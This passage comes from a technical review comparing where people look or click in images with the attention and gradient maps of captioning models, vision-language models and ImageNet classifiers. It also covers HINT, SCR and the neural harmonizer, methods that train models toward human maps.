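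He and colleagues also tested whether the model's attention agrees more with human gaze when its captions are better. For each image, they compared this agreement with the caption's CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The rank correlation was 0.01. They then split both the gaze and the model's attention into sequences of maps and measured the distance between the sequences after stretching them to line up. The distance averaged 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap, and its correlation with caption quality was -0.05. These results are hard to reconcile with the regressions on VQA-MHUG, though a caption can usually be good in more ways than a VQA answer can.

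He and colleagues also searched the 512 internal maps of VGG-16, an image network not trained to write captions, for maps that were strongly active in the regions people looked at most. They found at least one matching map for 77.9% of these regions. With 512 maps to choose from, some matches would occur by chance, and they did not report how many an untrained network would produce.

### Two encoders and two decoders

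The models in these studies are several generations old, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one matches people better than another. To address this, Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models that differed only in their encoder, which turns the picture into features, and their decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN), which builds features up from neighbouring pixels, or a vision transformer (ViT), which splits the picture into patches and exchanges information among them. The decoder was either an LSTM, an older design that keeps a running summary of the words so far, or a Transformer.

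All four models learned from the same roughly 414,000 captions with the same settings. Christian and colleagues then trained them further on 3,299 captions about what a person in the picture was paying attention to. Each model therefore had one version for each of the two tasks that the 49 participants performed on 200 images.

| Model | Share of ceiling, person's attention | Share of ceiling, whole scene | Patches covered, out of 196 | Similarity of maps between tasks |
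|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | about 195 | 0.745 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% | about 195 | 0.767 |
| CNN and Transformer | 74% | 60% | 91 to 118 | 0.344 |
| ViT and Transformer | 57% | 47% | 121 to 148 | 0.349 |
| People | | | 18 and 26 | 0.658 |

Decoder choice explained 43% of the variation in agreement between participants' scores, and encoder choice explained 9%. Christian and colleagues note that the comparison is not perfectly controlled because the Transformer decoders were also larger and deeper than the LSTMs.

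The number of patches covered comes from the entropy of each map, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. A map with equal weights covers all 196 patches. The maps from models with an LSTM decoder came within one patch of that, which implies a typical weight differed from the average by only about 10%. These maps are averages over all the words in a caption, so the weights for a single word may have been sharper. The averaged maps had the best scores even though they give almost no information about which patches mattered.

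Rank correlation makes this possible. Suppose we mix 2% of the six-patch model map from the section on measures with 98% of a flat map. The scores then run from 0.164 to 0.169, too close for anyone to see a difference between the patches. The rank correlation with the human map stays at 0.14 because the order of the patches has not changed. Pearson's correlation, NSS and AUC also stay the same, since shrinking all the differences between scores by the same factor does not affect them. KL divergence improves from 0.57 to 0.27, the value for a flat map.

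Christian and colleagues checked their ranking with five other measures, and each LSTM model beat the Transformer model with the same encoder on all of them. A nearly flat map can still score highly on four of the five (Pearson's correlation, NSS, AUC and shuffled AUC) if it orders the patches well. Only histogram intersection, which adds up the overlap between two maps, depends directly on how flat they are. The LSTM models led on that measure too, so their advantage is not just a product of rank correlation. Their maps ordered the patches better, but most of the measures did not lower their scores for being flat.

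Christian and colleagues suggest another reason why diffuse maps might score well. People have to explore a new picture before they know what to describe, while a model processes all 196 patches at once. A map that covers the whole image can account for these exploratory fixations.

The Transformer models' maps changed much more between the tasks. Christian and colleagues present this as a resemblance to people, whose gaze also changes with the task, but the human figure of 0.658 is closer to the LSTM models' figures than to the Transformer models'. The human figure is probably a little low, because the human maps are averages over groups of 27 and 22 people and still contain some noise. Each task also used a separately trained version of the models, so some of the change in their maps may come from the extra training.

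### Choosing the best head

An LSTM decoder of this kind computes one set of attention weights for each word, so there is one map to score. The Transformer decoders had 32 heads and so 32 candidate maps. Christian and colleagues picked the head that agreed best with gaze on 160 of the images, scored it on the other 40, and repeated this until every image had been used for testing. This reduces the risk of overrating a head that did well by luck on particular images, and they estimate that luck added at most 0.003 to any correlation.

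The procedure still favours the model, because the map that most resembles gaze out of 32 will normally score higher than a typical one, and the researchers need human gaze to find it. The 47% to 74% for the Transformer models therefore describes their most human-like head. This selection could only help the Transformers, so it does not weaken the finding that the LSTM models agreed better with gaze.

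It matters more for the two large VLMs that Christian and colleagues tested in the same way, without further training. Molmo 7B-D had 784 heads to choose from and Qwen3.5 9B had 128. The table compares them with the best of the four small models and with two simple maps. One averages people's fixations on all the other images, and the other marks every person in the picture, using outlines drawn by annotators. The last two columns show the agreement that remains after accounting for people's tendency to look at the center of an image.

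| Map | Person's attention | Whole scene | Person's attention, centre removed | Whole scene, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Average fixations on other images | 74% | 94% | -2% | -3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

Christian and colleagues describe the small model, with about 63 million parameters, as comparable to VLMs with 7 to 9 billion, which is correct by raw agreement. With the centre removed, however, Molmo leads by 10 points on one task and 35 on the other, so a good part of the small model's score came from a preference for the middle. Size alone does not produce agreement, because Qwen3.5 trails the small model in every column. Qwen3.5's map was also the coarsest, at 8 by 8 patches.

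When the task was to say what a person was paying attention to, a map that simply outlines everybody reached 98% of the ceiling, and no model matched it. Participants had to look at people to do this task, so a model could score well by detecting people even if it had not worked out what they were attending to.

Christian and colleagues also used the attention maps to predict brain activity that other researchers had recorded from eight people viewing about 1,000 images. This time the choice of encoder mattered, with the CNN predicting better than the ViT, and the choice of decoder had no overall effect. The maps predicted activity worst in parietal cortex, the region usually associated with directing attention. The volunteers in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre and were doing a memory task, which may partly explain these results. Even so, a component that makes a model's attention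 more like human gaze does not necessarily improve its predictions of brain activity.

### Searching and free viewing

In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Han Zhang tested whether changing the goal shifts the attention of two larger VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, the way it shifts people's gaze. The study used 4,887 images. Ten people had searched them for an object such as a bottle or a clock, and ten others had viewed them freely before a memory test.

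Zhang built the main maps from the models' answers, not their internals. The prompt told the model either that it was searching for a named object or that it was viewing the image to remember it, and asked for a ranked list of locations with coordinates. Each model answered 20 times per image. Zhang marked the top five points of each answer on a blank image and blurred the result into a map. Zhang blurred the human fixations the same way. The scores are Pearson correlations, averaged over images.

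| Model and its instruction | Object present: searchers | Object present: free viewers | Object absent: searchers | Object absent: free viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, search | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, free viewing | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

In every case the model's map matched people with the same goal better than people with the other goal. The gaps were widest when the task was to search for an object that was present, at 0.73 against 0.15 for Qwen and 0.70 against 0.16 for Gemma. The prompt told the model to point to the object if it was visible, and people searching for the object looked at it after only two or three fixations on average. The high scores therefore mainly reflect the model's ability to locate a named object.

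Images without the object are a better test, because the model has to suggest where a bottle might be. The correlations with searchers fall to 0.45 and 0.40. Earlier researchers had scored DeepGaze II, a fixation predictor trained on human gaze, at 0.30 on this kind of search, and a model trained on this very gaze dataset at 0.54. The VLMs had no gaze training, so their scores are respectable, but they did not reproduce the order in which people searched. Qwen often concluded in its written reasoning that the object was missing before listing places where it might have been. In those cases, the model chose its points by guessing at a search it did not need to carry out.

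Zhang also built maps from attention weights, and these are closer to the maps in the other studies. For the search prompt, the maps used the weights from the object's name to each image patch, minus the weights from the rest of the prompt. Heads that concentrated on a few places counted for more in the average. Zhang chose layers by their agreement with human fixations on 54 separate images, so here too human data helped select the part of the model compared with people.

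With the object present, Gemma's attention weights correlated at 0.63 with searchers and 0.07 with free viewers. With the object absent, Gemma's correlations were 0.15 and 0.03, and Qwen's were 0.21 and 0.15. Zhang emphasises that the weights matched searchers better than free viewers in all of these comparisons. But when the object was absent, most of the agreement with searchers appeared only in the points that the models named. One possible reason is that the weights come from when the model was reading the prompt, before it had reasoned about where a bottle would be. Another is that weights from a few selected layers capture only part of what produces the answer.

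### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Recent work on VLMs gives reasons to doubt that models use what they attend to, an assumption behind the 2016 hope that better attention would bring better answers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) includes a test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on counting in altered images of familiar things, such as three-legged animals and changed flags and car logos. The researchers measured last-layer attention from the number in the model's answer to each image patch. The attention fell on the right details, such as the legs, but the number was often wrong. The researchers infer that the model sees the correct details but that memorised knowledge, such as that dogs have four legs, largely determines the answer.

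A human attention map for the same question would presumably also cover the legs, so the model would score well on the images it gets wrong. The evidence is limited to heat maps laid over pictures, from one layer of one model. Earlier layers may already have determined the answer, in which case the last layer's weights would not show what produced it.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the same pattern is common across VLMs. Attention shifts from the text to the image across the layers, and the deep layers concentrate on a few regions, often the ones that contain the evidence for the answer. The models still frequently answered wrongly. Highlighting the regions that the deep layers attended to, during inference and with no extra training, consistently raised accuracy across the models and benchmarks tested. This suggests that the models had not been making full use of those regions.

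## Recognition accuracy and agreement with human maps

Based on only two VQA models, Das and colleagues suspected that more accurate models would agree slightly better with people. Fel and colleagues tested this idea on 84 image classifiers, but concluded that as classifiers have become more accurate, they have come to agree less with people about which parts of a picture matter. Classifiers suit this test because a network and a person can do the same task, naming the object in a photograph.

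### Eighty-four classifiers and the ClickMe maps

Fel and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet, in which each photograph has one label out of 1,000. A network's accuracy is the share of unseen photographs for which its top category matches the label. Fifty of the networks were convolutional networks that had learned from ImageNet alone. The others included vision transformers, networks with extra training data, networks that had first learned from images without labels (self-supervised training), and networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. (The numbers given for the separate types add up to 85.)

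For every network and photograph, they computed the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. They chose this old method because it runs quickly and works the same way on every network, with no settings to adjust. For the human side, they averaged each photograph's ClickMe maps, which players had made by painting over the parts that would help a network name the object. The normalised agreement over $N$ photographs is

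$$A = \frac{1}{0.66}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho(h_n, m_n)$$

where $h_n$ and $m_n$ are the human and model maps of photograph $n$, $\rho$ is the rank correlation, and 0.66 is the rank correlation between random halves of the players.

DenseNet121 had the highest score for agreement with human maps, 38%, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNext, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored only 22%, or about 0.15. Against the corrected ceiling of 0.89, the two scores would be about 28% and 16%.

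BagNet33, which is right only 63.0% of the time, also scored 22%, so agreement did not fall steadily over the whole range of accuracy. Fel and colleagues claim that it peaked at DenseNet121 and declined in the more accurate networks. They illustrate this with a Pareto frontier, a line through the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and agreement. Such a line slopes downwards in any collection of networks unless one of them is best at both, so the slope alone is weak evidence of a trade-off. The size of the drop is better evidence, since the most accurate network scored little more than half as high as DenseNet121.

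Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into one map, which is brightest near the middle, and scored it against the maps of individual photographs. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradient maps that matched the players' maps better than this average did. Fel and colleagues think the centre bias comes from where objects sit in ImageNet photographs, not from a habit of the players. Whatever causes this bias, some of the difference between networks' scores may come from how far their gradient maps spread towards the edges.

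The maps also differed in content. The networks' maps included more of the surroundings, while players kept mostly to parts of the object.

Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 200 photographs from Clicktionary, the earlier game in which a second person had to recognise the object, and found the same decline among the more accurate networks. The networks' scores on the two sets of maps correlated at 0.77.

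### Marking the same region and using it differently

A saliency map shows where the evidence lies, but two observers can use the same region in different ways. Suppose a person and a network both mark a dog's head, so their maps agree closely. The person may need the arrangement of ears, eyes and muzzle, while the network may need only the texture of the fur, which is present in any small patch of the head. Covering half of the head would then probably reduce the person's accuracy more than the network's. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) similarly argues that saliency maps reveal where a model looks but not what it perceives there. In Fel's user tests, the maps were enough to expose biases in simple cases but were of little help in complex ones.

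To compare how people and networks use the evidence, Fel and colleagues ran an experiment with partly hidden pictures.

1. They took the Clicktionary photographs, 100 of animals and 100 of other things, and turned them grey so that colour could not give the answer away. The ten categories included border collies, panthers, school buses and speedboats.
2. A program started from the pixel that people had marked as most important and grew a connected region outwards, favouring other important pixels. It stopped when the region covered a set share of the marked pixels, from 1% to 100%.
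3. The program placed this region in the middle of a background of noise, made by scrambling the picture.
4. Each of 199 online participants saw a given photograph once, at one level of concealment, for 400 milliseconds. They had 550 milliseconds in total to press a key for "animal" or "not an animal". (The appendix gives 650.)
5. The networks received the same pictures. Fel and colleagues counted a network's answer as "animal" if its top category was an animal.

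The time limit makes people rely on the first, fast pass through the visual system, which most resembles the one-way processing in these networks. People in a hurry also make mistakes on intact images, so Fel and colleagues divided each observer's accuracy by that observer's accuracy on intact images. The resulting curve shows how quickly accuracy rises as more of the important region appears.

The more accurate networks again matched people less well. A standard vision transformer needed more of the object than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. BagNet33 matched the human curve most closely, though it had the same low ClickMe score as ConvNext. BagNet33 adds up evidence from small patches without regard to how they fit together, which seems an unlikely way for people to recognise a panther. A network can therefore have a human-like curve without recognising objects as people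 do, because the curve shows how accuracy depends on the visible area, not which features produced the answer.

The experiment also does not fully separate "how" from "where". The program revealed the parts that people had marked, so a network that depends on the animal's flank or the grass behind it will do badly on the early fragments, however it uses the features it sees. The fragments also look very different from ImageNet photographs, so part of a network's score must reflect how well it tolerates unusual images.

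Networks that agreed better with people on ClickMe tended to have more human-like curves (a correlation of 0.51). The correlation between the Clicktionary scores and the curves was only 0.21, which is not statistically significant, even though the experiment used Clicktionary's own photographs and maps. All three tests show a decline among accurate networks, but a network's rank on one test is not always a good predictor of its rank on another.

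### The follow-ups of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Linsley and colleagues again measured agreement with ClickMe maps, using hundreds of networks from a public library that covers about ten years of computer vision. They correlated the maps with smoothed gradients, which are less speckled than plain ones. The highest agreement now came from an adversarially trained ResNet50, a network whose training included images altered to fool it. Agreement rose with accuracy up to the level of this network, then dropped steeply among more accurate ones.

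Linsley and colleagues write that the ResNet50 captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Capturing that much variance would require a correlation of about 0.7, which is nearly three times the best raw score of 2022 and higher than the agreement between two halves of the players. The 50% is more likely to be the normalised agreement, which was 38% for DenseNet121.

They attribute the decline to newer networks learning to use features such as background textures and overall image statistics. For example, some vision transformers relied on watermarks and backgrounds. They also looked for design choices associated with higher agreement. Training data and training method were both related to agreement among networks less accurate than the ResNet50, but not among the more accurate ones. So the usual ways of improving a classifier do not seem to restore the lost agreement.

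In the same article, Linsley and colleagues ran a test that needed neither clicks nor saliency maps. They used the networks' internal activity to predict how neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects, had responded to pictures. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then worsened. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a corrected version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Monkey neurons are a different standard from human maps, but the similar rise and fall makes it less likely that the ClickMe result is only an artefact of using gradients.

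Linsley and colleagues cite repeated findings that more accurate networks agree better with people about what a picture shows, and that even their patterns of mistakes have become more like people's. A network's answers can become more similar to people's even as it relies on evidence less like the evidence people use.

The networks in these surveys differ in architecture, size, training data and much else, so a comparison across them cannot isolate a cause. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed one factor and held the rest constant. Ordinary classifiers learn only to predict the label $y$ from the image $x$, which is called discriminative training. Generative training teaches a model which images are likely in the first place. The two combine in one equation:

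$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term on the right rewards correct labels and the second rewards a good model of the images. A single network can supply both, because its class scores give label probabilities and can also be combined into a score for how plausible the image is. Chang Ortega and colleagues weighted the first term by $1-\alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$, after rescaling them so that neither dominated. They trained eleven versions of one network, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0 (an ordinary classifier) to 1 (a model that learns nothing about labels).

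Agreement with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$ and lower at both ends of the range. The ordinary classifier, trained only to predict labels, produced diffuse, fragmented maps. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the maps concentrated on the parts of the object that people mark, and with more generative training they became less focused again. Changing the training objective alone can therefore change how well a network's maps agree with people's.

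It is uncertain how much of the decline in the large surveys this explains. The experiment used one moderate-sized network design with two training runs per setting. To save computation, the network worked on a compressed version of each photograph, and the researchers used a separate, fixed decoder to carry the gradients back to the pixels. All eleven versions used the same decoder, so they can be compared fairly with one another, but their scores are not directly comparable with those of 2022. The gradient is described in terms of the model's energy, and it is also unclear whether this energy is the score for the named category or for the plausibility of the whole image. If it is for the whole image, the maps don't explain the classification.

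Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a low $\alpha$ works best on ClickMe because people mark the features that best separate one category from another, though they acknowledge that this explanation is after the fact. The best $\alpha$ was higher on five other comparisons with people, reaching 0.8 for predicting how people split over the label of an ambiguous image, so the most human-like network on ClickMe was not the most human-like on the others.

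These three ClickMe studies are not independent, since they all use gradients and share an author, Thomas Serre, whose group created ClickMe.

### Whether the trend depends on gradients

Plain gradient maps are speckled, and the speckle may differ between kinds of network. ClickMe maps are smooth and only roughly accurate at the pixel level, so a network could score lower because of its map's texture even if it relied on the right region. Fel and colleagues checked this by shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages the speckle away. The decline in agreement remained at both scales, and they conclude that smoothing is not enough to remove it. The 2025 results with smoothed gradients are consistent with this, although a different network had the highest agreement.

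A harder objection is that a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a dog's face already gives a network more than enough evidence to classify the image, changing the face slightly will hardly affect the score, so the gradient there will be small however much the network depends on the face. If this happens more often in accurate networks, their gradient maps would look less like human maps for a reason unrelated to which parts of the image they use. Coarser maps do not help because they average the same gradients. An occlusion test on the same networks would address the objection.

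Fel and colleagues' results for the vision transformer show how much the choice of map can matter. The transformer's gradients had an agreement of 28.7% with the human maps. Fel and colleagues also computed attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch feeds the final output. The rollout map had a correlation of 0.393 with the ClickMe maps. It is unclear whether this figure is raw, which would make the normalised value about 60%, or already divided by the ceiling, which would make it 39%. Either way, the rollout map agreed with people better than the gradients of any of the 84 networks.

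The rollout map is not necessarily the right one. Fel and colleagues also trained a copy of the transformer to have human-like gradients, which raised its gradient agreement to 72.6% but barely changed the rollout figure, at 0.38. They infer that the training changed how the network turns visual information into a decision, but not how it allocates attention. If so, the two kinds of map describe different aspects of the network, and the decline in agreement has so far been shown only for gradient maps.

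*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of map on five network designs, from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to a vision transformer, using only 25 images. Each image had six human maps. Three came from eye tracking while people viewed the image freely, searched for an object, or searched for the most striking thing. The other three came from people who rated how recognisable small patches were, noticed whether a dot had moved, or remembered where a dot had been. Agreement between the six maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, so Langlois and colleagues also computed the component they had in common.

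Maps from guided backpropagation, the refined pixel-gradient method, matched the human maps better than class-activation maps or the weights of learned attention modules did. The best guided backpropagation maps correlated at 0.71 with the common component and at 0.36 to 0.65 with the individual human maps. Langlois and colleagues blurred each network's maps by the amount that best fitted the human data, which would normally inflate the scores, but when they chose the blur on half the data and tested on the rest, the best correlation was still 0.72.

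In this study, the type of saliency map explained 35.9% of the variation in agreement, the network's architecture 25.3% and the training images 1.5%. A survey that compares networks with a single saliency method might therefore rank them differently if it used another. The best match came from AlexNet, the oldest of the five architectures. This is consistent with agreement with people declining as networks advance, but five architectures are too few to establish a trend.

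The two studies also differ on whether attention weights or gradients agree better with human maps. Fel and colleagues found that attention weights did, while Langlois and colleagues found the reverse. However, they tested different computations that are both called attention. Fel and colleagues used the weights that mix information between patches throughout a transformer. Langlois and colleagues used extra modules in convolutional networks that learn a mask over the image.

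Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the agreement mattered for recognition. They hid parts of the images according to the networks' maps and asked people to recognise the objects quickly. People found these images easier than images with control masks. Masks made from the human maps also affected how well the networks recognised the images. This is stronger support than a correlation, because the regions a network's map marked as important also helped people recognise the objects.

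### Noisy labels, clicks and other human tasks

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, though many photographs contain several objects and some labels are wrong. A network can gain accuracy by learning which of two objects the labellers tended to name, or which backgrounds go with which labels. Fel and colleagues concede that this complicates their result. The newest networks may be better than people and have found evidence that people miss. But because the labels are noisy, they think it equally likely that the latest gains come partly from such shortcuts.

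Label noise can misstate how accurate a network is, but it does not enter the correlation between a gradient map and a ClickMe map. Noise in the test labels could therefore reorder networks by measured accuracy without lowering any network's agreement with the human maps. Label noise could lower agreement only by changing what networks learn, which is the shortcut explanation.

Linsley and colleagues measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per photograph. Five people had labelled 80% of its validation images over a year. Of the networks tested, 111 (30%) were as accurate as people and 4 were more accurate. Linsley and colleagues describe this check for the comparison with monkey neurons. The reversal there also appeared on the original ImageNet and on harder versions of it, so it does not depend on one set of labels.

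ClickMe's maps could also bias the result if they partly reflect VGG16, the network its players were teaching. The repetition on Clicktionary mostly addresses this concern, because players of that game had human partners. But both games used the same kind of task, in which players marked regions to help a partner.

*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the human task matters when comparing human attention maps with Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network. People either categorised pictures while an eye tracker followed their natural gaze, deliberately pointed their gaze at the relevant areas, or selected those areas by hand. The pictures showed single objects, indoor scenes or landscapes.

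| Pictures | How the human task affected agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Single objects | highest for selection by hand, with little difference between the two gaze tasks |
| Indoor scenes | lowest for natural gaze |
| Landscapes | equally low for all three tasks |

ClickMe combines selection by hand with photographs that mostly show one object. Müller and colleagues found that this combination of task and picture favoured the network, so the low ClickMe scores are unlikely to come from an unfavourable human task. However, a study using gradients instead of Grad-CAM could give different results.

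The landscapes show a limit of the whole comparison. People can recognise a desert or a coast at a glance from its overall layout and colours, without moving their eyes to any particular spot. They also seldom look at uniform areas such as sky or sand, even when these help to identify the scene. In such cases, a human map records where people looked after recognising the picture, and the saliency map of a network that classifies deserts by their sand will differ from it. Unmarked areas also mean different things in the two maps. People may have taken in little of what they did not look at, whereas a standard convolutional network processes the whole image equally, and the dark parts of its saliency map are those that contributed little to the decision.

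Müller and colleagues also review earlier comparisons of gaze with networks without a language part. Agreement was mostly low, but they cite a 2019 study in which deeper networks agreed better with people than shallower ones. This need not contradict the later decline in agreement, because Linsley and colleagues found that agreement rose with accuracy among the weaker networks, and a 2019 study would not have included the most accurate networks of the 2020s.

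Self-supervised training is another possible exception. Linsley and colleagues write that no recent self-supervised method has led to better models of primate vision. The title of an eye-tracking study, *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, cited in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), suggests otherwise. Both claims could be true, because the first is based on neurons and gradient maps and the second on gaze.

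## Training models to look where people look

Accurate image classifiers have come to agree less with people about which parts of a picture matter, and one possible remedy is to train the agreement in. A model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Researchers can add a second term that grows as the model's map departs from a human map of the same image:

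$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(M, H)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, $M$ is the model's map, $H$ is the human map, $D$ is a measure of the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The model needs human maps only during training. Researchers hope that a model trained to focus on the banana will stop answering "hot dog" by default. Systems differ in the distance measure they use and in the map they train, which may consist of gradients or attention weights.

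### HINT and SCR

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues proposed HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) in *Taking a HINT*. It takes a VQA model that has already learned to answer questions, such as UpDown, and continues the training with an extra penalty:

1. Each detected region of the image gets a human importance score, taken from the VQA-HAT sharpening maps.
2. Each region also gets a sensitivity, which measures how much a small change to the region's features would change the probability of the correct answer.
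3. The penalty compares the two sets of scores pair by pair and grows when the model ranks two regions in the opposite order from people.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, write the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $i$ as a sum of gradients over the region's features $v_{ik}$:

$$S_i(a) = \sum_k \frac{\partial P(a \mid \text{image, question})}{\partial v_{ik}}$$

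If $h_i$ is the human score of region $i$, a simple penalty for wrongly ordered pairs is

$$D_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i,j\,:\,h_i > h_j} \max(0,\; S_j - S_i)$$

Suppose the six patches of the earlier example are regions, and the model map gives their sensitivities. Patch 1 ranks first for people and last for the model, so its order is wrong relative to all five others. Its sensitivity differs from theirs by 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, which sum to a penalty of 0.70. The other ten pairs add nothing. Training will raise the model's sensitivity to patch 1 and lower its sensitivity to the rest. However, a model can also reduce this simple form of the penalty without correcting the order, because dividing all its sensitivities by ten divides the penalty by ten.

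Wu and Mooney's method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), divides the regions into influential and non-influential ones, so it does not need a full ranking. It applies two penalties. The first applies when the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. The second applies when a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct answer to the region that most influences the correct answer. This addresses the hot-dog case, in which the model relied on the right region but gave the wrong answer. Wu and Mooney got better results when they chose the influential regions from people's written explanations than from human attention maps.

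### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues built a similar penalty for image classifiers, which they call the neural harmonizer. It compares the network's gradient map with the ClickMe map of the same photograph at several levels of detail:

$$L = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z(P_i(M))^{+} - z(P_i(H))^{+}\right\rVert_2 + L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The steps inside the first term are as follows.

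1. $P_i$ produces the map at level $i$ of a pyramid. Level 1 is the map itself, and each further level is a blurred, smaller copy of the one before.
2. $z$ rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. The plus sign sets everything below average to zero, so that only the important areas count.
4. The penalty is the distance between the two results, added up over the $N$ levels.

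$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy classification loss, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small. With rescaling, a network can't lower the penalty by shrinking all its gradients, as it could with the simple ranking penalty.

In the six-patch example, only patches 1 and 2 of the human map are above average, with rescaled scores of 1.86 and 0.67. In the model map, patches 2, 3 and 4 are above average, with scores of 1.47, 0.92 and 0.37. The distance between the two maps is 2.26. Merging neighbouring patches into three pairs reduces the distance to 1.65, because the first pair is slightly above average in the model map too. The coarse levels therefore reward a network for highlighting roughly the right area, even if the fine detail is wrong.

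Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way: VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer. Photographs without a ClickMe map contributed only to the classification loss. On photographs outside the training set, the transformer's normalised agreement with ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a raw correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48). Its accuracy improved by about 4%, with no change to its architecture. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0's agreement with people also rose substantially, but its accuracy improved little.

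This result shows that the trade-off between accuracy and agreement is not inevitable in image recognition. It is less clear that the human content of the maps caused the gain in accuracy. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet50 matched their published accuracy when trained with the same settings but without the harmonizer. They do not report this check for the transformer, which benefited most, so the training settings may account for some of its gain. They also do not describe a run that paired each photograph with the map of a different one, which would show how much of the improvement comes from any smooth, central target.

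### Training on irrelevant regions

Shrestha and colleagues tested HINT and SCR in this way. Both methods were known for their results on VQA-CP v2, a version of a VQA dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For instance, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test set. A model that relies on the answers common in training therefore does badly. UpDown scored 40.1% on the test set, and HINT and SCR raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, apparently because the models had learned to look at the right regions.

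To find out, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human importance scores. The irrelevant version used one minus the human score, so the model learned to favour the regions people had ignored. In two random versions, each region got a random number between 0 and 1, which stayed fixed in one version and changed on every pass through the data in the other. The table gives the results for HINT, averaged over five runs, with accuracy in percent. VQA v2 is the ordinary dataset, in which the common answers are the same in training and testing. The last column gives the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human maps on VQA-CP.

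| Training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test | VQA-CP test, yes/no questions | VQA v2 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, no penalty | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 0.011 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 0.102 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 60.3 | -0.005 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 0.051 |
| Zero-out penalty, 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 62.6 | -0.105 |

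For both HINT and SCR, training on irrelevant regions gave scores within 0.3 percentage points of those from relevant ones. SCR scored 49.1% with relevant regions and 49.2% with irrelevant ones. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Every version lost 8 to 14 points of accuracy on the training set. They argue that the penalty makes the model forget which answers were common in training. This helps on VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and test, and hurts on VQA v2, where they do not. Results by question type support this explanation. HINT's accuracy on yes/no questions rose by 24 points with human maps and by 26 with irrelevant regions. Its accuracy on counting questions, which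 should benefit most from looking in the right place, rose by less than 2 points.

If the account is right, a penalty that has nothing to do with images should work equally well. Shrestha and colleagues tried one:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a loss computed separately for each possible answer. $P$ holds the model's scores for all the answers and $A$ holds the correct ones. The second term compares the scores with a list of zeros, so it penalises the model for every confident answer, right or wrong. With this penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9%, more than HINT with human maps.

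After that, it is hard to see the accuracy gain as evidence of better use of the image. The human maps did have some effect, though. On questions other than yes/no and counting, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions, 46.4% with irrelevant ones and 45.1% with random ones. Its yes/no scores showed the opposite pattern, so overall accuracy was almost the same in all three cases. The difference on the other questions may reflect some benefit from relevant regions, but even the best of those scores is only 0.8 points above UpDown's.

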